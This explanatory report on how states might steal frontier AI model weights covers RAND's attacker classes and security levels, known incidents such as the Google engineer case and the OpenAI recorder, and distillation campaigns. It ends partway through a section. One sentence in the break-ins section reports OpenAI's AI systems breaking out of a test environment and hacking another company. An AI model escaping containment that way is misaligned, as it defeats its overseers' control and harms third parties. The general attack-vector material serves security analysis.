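# State Theft of AI Model Weights and Military Takeover of AI Laboratories

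## What model weights are and how attackers and defences are ranked

A stored AI model is mostly one very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them by training the model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and after training the file holds nearly everything the model can do. Anyone who copies it can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions on users. Governments have strong reasons to want a copy of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and they have better means than anyone else of getting it. A state might steal the file in secret, send soldiers into the building that holds it, or use its legal power over the company that made it.

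Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote it for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

### The file

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, and repeats. The computation is mostly multiplying long lists of numbers by the weights, layer after layer. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and what happens in each. Training starts with the architecture and more or less random weights, then gradually adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens of text so that they predict the text better. After training, the weights don't change, and the same file serves every user.

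The size of the file is the number of weights times the storage each one uses. Forward Future, a technology newsletter, calculates that a model with 10 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 20 terabytes. Most developers of closed models do not publish these figures. When RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models were terabytes in size, it had only an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 to rely on.

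The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a better public yardstick in July 2026, when it released the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each and reports scores close to those of the best closed models of that summer. Kimi K3 scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored about ten points lower than Fable on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder and broader test.

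At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, partly because the format stores scaling factors with the weights. An ordinary computer cannot run a model of that size, but a portable drive can hold it, and a steady connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in about three and a half hours. RAND still says size helps the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to monitor or prevent than the transfer of a small file.

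Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The developer also cannot get the copy back. Each copy is exact and can be copied again, and the weights contain no mechanism for reporting their location or being switched off remotely. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, but it has none of these controls over a copy that someone else runs. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, sees some use for legal take-down requests against large and heavily used models, because those tend to run in commercial data centres. If a state runs its copy in its own data centre, there is no outside operator to receive such a request. By 2024, according to Nevo and colleagues, at least one leading model of its time, and arguably two, had leaked permanently.

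### What a thief still needs, and what the theft saves

According to RAND, a thief who steals a model's weights also needs its architecture and the computing power to run it, but neither is much of an obstacle. The architecture is so little information that an engineer could memorise it. Many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

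The computing power can be rented or bought. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental firm Vast.ai, lists one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips as enough to run the model, and the firm rents out hardware of that class. Yotta Labs (2026), another vendor, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. The numbers probably differ because serving many users at a good speed takes more chips than holding one copy in memory. Both numbers are small for a government. But a state that wanted tens of thousands of copies working at once, on hacking or on weapons research, would need a data centre, and its gain from the theft would depend on how many chips it had.

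Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND's figures, now dated, were $78 million in computing costs to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the price of training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Training has become much more expensive since GPT-4, but estimates of the increase depend on the method. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's database up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, instead reports that training costs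 are growing 3.5-fold a year, which would mean about a sixtyfold rise since GPT-4. The database covers only some models and may omit the most expensive recent runs, so the tenfold figure is best read as a minimum.

The final training run is the smaller part of what a developer pays. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Someone who steals the weights benefits from that work without paying for it, including the experiments that failed. Budgets have kept growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's company-wide spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch also finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises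 by 49% a year, which cuts the hardware cost of running a stolen model by about a third each year.

Two things limit a stolen model's value. The model stays as it was when stolen, while the computing power used to train its successors grows fivefold a year. It is also useful to a state only to the extent that it outperforms what the state could build itself or download for free, and in the summer of 2026 the free alternative was Kimi K3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes weights from knowledge of the developer's training methods. Weights give their holder a capability that works at once, while knowledge of the methods lets a state with enough chips and engineers build further models. That knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and weights can reveal some of it, but far from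 all.

### Ways in

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or guessing a password. A real operation usually combines several.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so even a fully updated system is vulnerable to it. According to RAND, a single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Leading states can draw on large stocks of them, and an attacker with fifty may get through defences that would stop an attacker with two.

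An air gap separates a computer or network from all outside networks, so data can cross only by a physical route such as a USB stick. Attackers have crossed air gaps with infected USB sticks. Air gaps also fail by accident, and one expert told RAND of about 300 unintended contacts a year on classified air-gapped networks. A model that answers customers over the internet cannot be air-gapped.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. The experts disagreed about many attack vectors but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

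Distillation means asking a model many questions and training a new model on the answers. This copies abilities without copying the weights, and it doesn't require breaking into anything. Nevo and colleagues include it among their attack vectors, but a state that distils a model gets an imitation and has to pay to train it.

### Five classes of attacker

How strong a defence must be depends on who is attacking. Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it.

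| Class | People and skills | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers; low-priority work by capable groups |
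| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer skills | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive resources | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies |
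| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The $10 million budget for an OC4 attack covers only the operation itself, not what the state has already spent on tools and trained people. The capacity behind the attack is therefore much larger than $10 million alone could buy.

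The classes rank operations, and one country can run operations in several classes. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an AI laboratory can become a target of one without being especially important. OC5 covers the few operations that such a state ranks highest. A laboratory faces an OC5 operation only if a government makes stealing the laboratory's weights one of its top priorities, which depends on what the models can do and what the government believes about them. An OC5 operation can cost more than the most expensive training run on Poleg's chart, so avoiding the cost of training would hardly justify it. The state would have to want the years of research behind the run, the time saved, or a model that it could not build for lack of chips.

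The classes were still in use two years later, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in July 2026. The lines between them are conventions, which Nevo and colleagues describe as thresholds along a continuum. The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5, where most state operations fall.

### Five levels of defence

Each security level is defined by the attacker class of the same number. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attackers, and the same pattern holds up to SL4. The definition of SL5 is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

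SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as two-factor login, regular software updates and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2 the company stores weights only on servers, logs every sensitive interaction with them and guards the data centre. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions weights that are still on researchers' laptops, so the server rule would change some current practice. SL2 measures are not designed to stop insiders, although insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

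SL3 adds protection against insiders. The company puts its copies of the weights under central control and gives fewer people access to them. Those people can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and an intruder has to get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and doesn't rely on software for the critical ones. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines, staff may not carry devices near them, and confidential computing protects the weights even while the model runs.

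SL5 has eight layers. The weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Everyone who enters works under supervision, and protection matches what the US government requires for top-secret material. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop, probably with help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements.

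A security level describes the whole system, so strength in one place does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent encryption does not protect the weights if a forgotten backup sits on an unguarded server. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Their opinions ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder OC5.

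### Theft, takeover and compulsion

The classes and levels best fit covert theft by a foreign state. An intelligence service copies the weights using hackers, recruits or both, and if it does this well, the laboratory notices late or never. The laboratory keeps its weights, staff and chips, and can go on to train a better model.

In a military takeover, armed force occupies a facility that holds the weights. The soldiers may be foreign, or they may belong to the country's own army, as in a coup. Everyone at the site will notice the takeover. The attacker gets the computers as well as the weights, while a thief has to find computing power elsewhere. The attacker can use the computers only if the electricity, the cooling and some of the staff keep working, and the owner loses the use of them. The amount of computing power seized can be large. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre,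 Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. RAND includes military takeover among its 38 vectors. It considers the assault itself not too difficult for a state's trained forces, but warns of "enormous cost" and probable retaliation, and its experts gave the vector low scores for feasibility.

In government compulsion, a state uses legal or political power, rather than stealth or soldiers, to control a laboratory or data centre on its own territory, whether the company is based there or only rents a building. The company's managers know about it, although the public may not. The government can gain more than a thief could, because control of a laboratory includes its engineers, their methods and their future models. Technical defences are less effective against compulsion because the people who run them are also subject to it. Nevo and colleagues mostly assume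 that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but they caution that a company's weights are much harder to secure if its own country's intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

Theft, compulsion and takeover differ in the means used. A foreign intelligence service that bribes an engineer for a drive containing model weights commits theft. If the engineer's own government orders the engineer to hand over the drive, it is using compulsion, and if it sends troops to enforce the order, the event becomes a takeover.

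The evidence on theft and takeover is uneven. Recorded cases of spying show only what attackers failed to hide, so they leave out much of the most skilled work. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Expert estimates fill part of that gap, but they rest on judgement. Assessments of the laboratories' defences show what an intruder would have to get past. Technical measurements show how much data can leave a network unnoticed and how much AI adds to a hacker's skill. Soldiers have seized data centres and strategic plants before, which shows that armies can take over such sites but not that one would do so for a model. Statutes and past emergencies show how far a government's powers over a company reach. Scenarios and game theory can trace how a crisis might unfold, but their conclusions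 are only as reliable as their stated assumptions.

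## Recorded spying, theft and leaks at AI developers

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. Developers have lost control of model weights several times, but nobody has publicly linked a state to any of those cases. In the cases where investigators suspect a state, or people close to one, the target was something other than weights.

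| Incident | What got out | How | Weights? | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | An image-generating model and code | Break-in | Yes | None known |
| Google, 2022–23 | More than 1,000 files on AI supercomputers | An engineer copied them | No | Prosecutors alleged one; the judge found the proof insufficient |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | Break-in to the messaging system | No | None known |
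| Meta, 2023 | The LLaMA models | Someone posted them online | Yes | None known |
| Mistral, 2024 | A compressed copy of an older model | A customer's employee posted it | Yes | None known |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Emails carrying malware | No | OpenAI suspected a group based in China |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | Access through a contractor | No copying reported | None known |
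| OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly talk in an executive meeting room | Hidden recorder | No | Prosecutors allege contacts with a Saudi royal and a Saudi military official |
| Several US developers, since 2024 | Billions of tokens of model output | Distillation | No | US agencies see "likely" Chinese government awareness |

### Break-ins from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their newest technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from The New York Times. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The executives made no announcement because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with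 no ties to a foreign government. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how AI companies protect their internal models, lists the episode among the industry's known security lapses.

The belief that no state was involved therefore rests on the company's own inquiry, and a competent intelligence service would try to look like a private hacker. The loss of messages may also have been more serious than it sounds, because engineers' discussions can contain training methods that a stolen weights file reveals only in part.

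The 2024 phishing attempt on OpenAI has a clearer foreign link. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had emailed its employees at their work and personal addresses. The senders posed as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and attached a compressed file. Opening the file would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets its operator run commands on the victim's computer, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said its filters stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The security firm Proofpoint had described the campaign that May and counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation.

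This is probably the closest the public record comes to a state intrusion at a frontier laboratory, and by all public accounts it failed. The attackers were described as "based in China", which does not establish that they worked for the Chinese government. A successful infection would have given them one employee's passwords and messages, but they would still have had to find a way from there to the servers that hold the weights.

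No company or government has publicly blamed a state for a network break-in at a frontier laboratory in 2025 or 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, names three cases that put state espionage on Silicon Valley's agenda, none of which was a break-in to a laboratory's network: a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir, the recorder at OpenAI, and an affair at the chipmaker Nvidia.

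Two other incidents from these years can be mistaken for state theft of model weights. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, but Anthropic's weights were not a target. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's own AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company.

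Outsiders have broken into an AI developer's systems and stolen model weights at least once. In October 2022, intruders got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-generating models, and its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. The model was a few gigabytes, hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model of 2026, and the company's security budget was far smaller than a frontier laboratory's.

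### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Prosecutors later put the total above 1,000. In the first indictment, in March 2024, they had said that Ding pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which hid the copying from Google for a time. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was working there. In December 2023, shortly before he left the company, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

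The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train its large models, including its own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the programs that make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Such designs could be worth as much as a finished model to a state that has engineers but struggles to buy the best American chips. The charges did not concern weights, and Ding's method would hardly have worked for files that large. The evidence at trial ran to more than 2,000 pages, or about two gigabytes even at a megabyte a page. The download of the Kimi K3 model is over 700 times as large.

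Most of the legal argument was about whether the theft was linked to the Chinese state. While still at Google, Ding became involved with Rongshu, a Chinese company that offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded another Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. According to the US Department of Justice, he wrote in his application that he would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", and the trial evidence showed that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage.

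Economic espionage is the heavier charge because prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. At a hearing in June, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding already had that intent when he uploaded the files in spring 2023, Courthouse News reported. In August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that he described the case as a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence. The theft convictions stand, Reuters reported.

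On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years on each count. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500.

It is unclear whether anyone in China received the files. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anyone. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The espionage charges failed because Ding's connections to Chinese technology companies did not amount to connections to the Chinese government, according to The Next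 Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported that the US government also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October 2026. Sanctions are administrative and don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they add little to the evidence of a state's involvement. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

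### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives these details and announces the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The case has not come to trial, and this account is the prosecution's.

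Before 28 September, Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and its leaders' locations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. In the same week, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypt its memory card. On 5 October, after OpenAI had found the recorder, Alfozan went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. That day, security staff found his unattended bag in another room, containing his wallet, identity card and a second, similar recorder.

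Limited evidence suggests that the Saudi government played a role. Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the family held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

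The tickets are the most direct connection to a government official, and they could be a favour, a payment or part of a job offer. Prosecutors wrote in a court filing that Alfozan may have wanted to advance his own business prospects, to aid a foreign government, "or both" (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). The complaint does not allege spying, though prosecutors have warned that they may bring further serious charges. Bhutia (2026), in *Espionage Comes For AI*, traces other Saudi ties, including a position at a Riyadh investment firm whose partners include a prince, and says that none of them proves Alfozan acted for a government. A judge first refused bail, but Alfozan was out on bond by late November, and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

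A recorder in a meeting room could capture research results, product plans and dealings with the government, but not model weights. According to the complaint, all three subjects came up in that room. A recording might also help someone prepare a later theft, if executives discuss where the company keeps its models and who can access them. The tools in this case were cheap and the alleged execution was careless. If the Saudi state did direct the operation, it was far below what RAND's upper attacker classes can do.

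### Applicants with false identities

Ding and Alfozan both got their jobs under their own names, but Anthropic says it has been, and expects to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Constantin quotes this passage from the filing that preceded the company's stock-market listing in November 2026. Anthropic also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

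Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about what could happen carries little information. "We have been" is more informative because it is a statement about the past for which the company is legally responsible. But Anthropic does not name a country or say whether any such applicant got a job. Some of these applicants may not have been after secrets, since North Korea has placed remote workers in many American companies mainly to collect their salaries. A worker placed for the wages would still have an employee's access, and their government could ask for more than the wages.

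### Leaks and borrowed access

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing method in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent removal requests to sites that hosted copies, but it could not recall the files. The four models had between 7 and 65 billion weights each and together took up about 235 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Whoever posted the link has never been publicly identified.

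A language model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in January 2024 when an anonymous user uploaded it under the name Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who tried it noticed that it performed close to GPT-4 on some tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was the company's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. Such a watermark can help a company work out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't stop the copy from spreading.

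The developers of LLaMA and Miqu had both given the weights to outsiders, so a single recipient could leak them without breaking into anything. Nevo and colleagues probably meant these two leaks when they counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as permanently lost by 2024. No state was behind the leaks, but any intelligence service could have downloaded the models, as anyone else could.

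Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group of users reached the model on the day this programme started, in April 2026, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Such access does not provide a copy of the weights, and the company can cut it off once it notices. Until then, the group could use the abilities that Anthropic had wanted to restrict, which might be enough for a state running a short operation.

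Anthropic had also made two mistakes of its own in March 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the planned announcement, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake released weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* takes this series of incidents as evidence that Anthropic's basic security was poor, which seems fair for routine errors. The incidents don't show how well the company guards its weights, because a laboratory can protect the servers that hold them far better than its website.

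### Distillation

To distil a model, a company writes many questions in a chosen field, such as programming, and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. It collects the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code and keeping only what works. Then it trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answers.

In the simplest version, the student learns in the same way that language models learn from ordinary text. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the sum

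L = −log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

where q is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Lowering the sum over millions of answers pulls the student towards the teacher's way of solving problems.

A developer can distil its own model better than an outside customer can, because it can see the probability the teacher model gave to every possible next token. A customer usually sees only the token the teacher picked. Answers that include the intermediate steps partly make up for this, because the student model can imitate the steps as well as the result. Developers therefore tend to hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and distillers try to get the models to write it out.

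The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. The agencies name six companies and say they have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

| Company | Period | Some of the US models used | What it sought or took |
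|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Reasoning, legal tasks and agent functions, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering and mathematics, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer-service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
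| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent functions, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of output |

The American developers do not offer their models in China, so the companies go through intermediaries. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which forward requests so that they seem to come from elsewhere. Other requests pass through cloud providers, or through resellers whose systems strip out information about the user. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When a developer blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. The companies also check whether the developer has started giving them worse answers.

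In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed some 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Such attributions depend on the developer's own account and payment data, which outsiders cannot check.

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, but this probably overstates its role. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and five billion tokens of distilled answers would be about 0.03 percent of that. A few billion tokens of good answers could still make a large difference in the last stages of training, which use much less text than the first and do much to determine how well a model reasons and follows instructions. But if distillation accounted for most of the models' abilities, the six companies' spending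 on chips and engineers would be hard to explain.

Some of the advisory's evidence is also questionable. The agencies list GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. All three came out in August or September 2025, after that period had ended and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on the model. These problems suggest that whoever compiled the lists did not check every item, but they do not refute the general charge, which agrees with what Anthropic had found.

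DeepSeek answered an earlier form of the accusation during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text that OpenAI's models wrote. Their reply concerns the first R1 and does not address the later campaigns.

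The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered them, paid for them or received the results. American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent, though the agencies may not be following that scale here. The agencies also accept in the advisory that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. They object that the companies got around regional bans and broke the developers' terms of use, which is closer to breach of contract than to burglary.

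A distiller does not get the teacher's weights, its architecture, or most of what the developer knows about training. It must already have a capable model of its own and the chips to train it further, and it gets only the abilities that its queries cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the imitations about as good as the original, but more careful tests showed that they had mostly picked up its style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

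That experiment used models of at most 13 billion weights, and student models have become much stronger since. If the agencies are right that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3, distillation can help a well-equipped company get close to the frontier. Distillation gives states less reason to steal the weights of models that anyone can query, but they still have reason to steal those of unreleased models, which outsiders cannot query and so cannot distill.

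### Why silence is weak evidence

The absence of a confirmed theft is reassuring only if thefts usually come to light. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially sees a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. If such a theft had an 80 percent chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 8 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 28 percent.

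The second figure is probably nearer the truth. For the public to hear of a theft, the laboratory has to notice it and then decide to disclose it. OpenAI did not tell the public about its 2023 break-in, which a newspaper revealed more than a year later. A government that learns of a theft through its own spying may say nothing, to protect its source. The thief has the most to lose from publicity and can use the model for hacking or weapons research without showing it to anyone.

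The known cases also come mostly from attackers who made mistakes. In one case, a recorder was found behind a television, and its alleged owner had left a second one in a bag with his identity card. RAND's experts knew of many skilled state attacks that stayed secret, and there is no obvious reason why AI laboratories would be an exception.

A lack of reported incidents may become slightly better evidence that none occurred. American rules require listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, and these rules have applied to Anthropic since November 2026. But the attorney general can delay a report on national security grounds, and companies cannot report incidents they have not detected.

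There is also some evidence that the weights of American models have not already been stolen. Six Chinese companies have used proxies and thousands of false accounts to distil these models. A company that held the weights of Claude or GPT-5 could query its own copy as often as it liked, without being blocked. The distillation campaigns therefore suggest that the six companies did not have the weights of the models they were querying. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model to themselves.

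Weak evidence that AI laboratories are secure does not show that anything has been stolen, and people close to them sometimes claim more than the record supports. Bhutia reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claimed in October 2026 to be "90 percent" certain that China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon may well be right, given how many people the two companies employ and how much their work is worth to a rival state. But a spy on the staff would not necessarily be able to steal the weights, since most employees have no way to copy a file of that size. No public case so far shows anyone copying a model's weights for a state.

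## Expert estimates of what states can do, and the past operations behind them

People who have worked for intelligence agencies know of operations that never became public, so asking them is one way to fill gaps in the public record. Nevo and colleagues asked such people, along with staff of AI companies, how feasible each of their 38 attack vectors is for each of the five attacker classes, which produced a table of 190 scores. Each score estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at one step of a theft against an ordinary company, not how likely it is to steal a frontier model's weights.

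### How RAND collected the scores

Of the 32 experts, 14 held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Four more had left such companies and worked independently. The others were six national security officials who specialised in information security, six prominent security industry figures and two specialists in insider threats. The experts RAND thanks by name include Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security. More than half knew from experience how AI developers work, but probably far fewer had seen a state operation from the attacker's side.

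The researchers took candidate vectors from published work and from the experts, then looked for cases in which each had worked against a real system. A vector without a public case could still make the list if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several testified that attackers had used it in operations that remain secret.

The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked what was wrong with the scores, and later held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were mistaken. If a typical expert commented on a third of the vectors, each score would be based on about eleven opinions, two of them from government.

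Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are what Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than arithmetic means. They also disregarded any score that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not do something its members had already done. This is sensible, but it mostly corrects underestimates of attackers, since hardly any evidence could disprove a claim that an attack is easy.

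RAND developed a stricter procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts usually answer separately, see how the group's answers vary, and then answer again. The 2024 table gives a single number in each cell and doesn't show how much the experts' answers varied. People who see a provisional number first also tend to keep their own estimates close to it.

### What a score means

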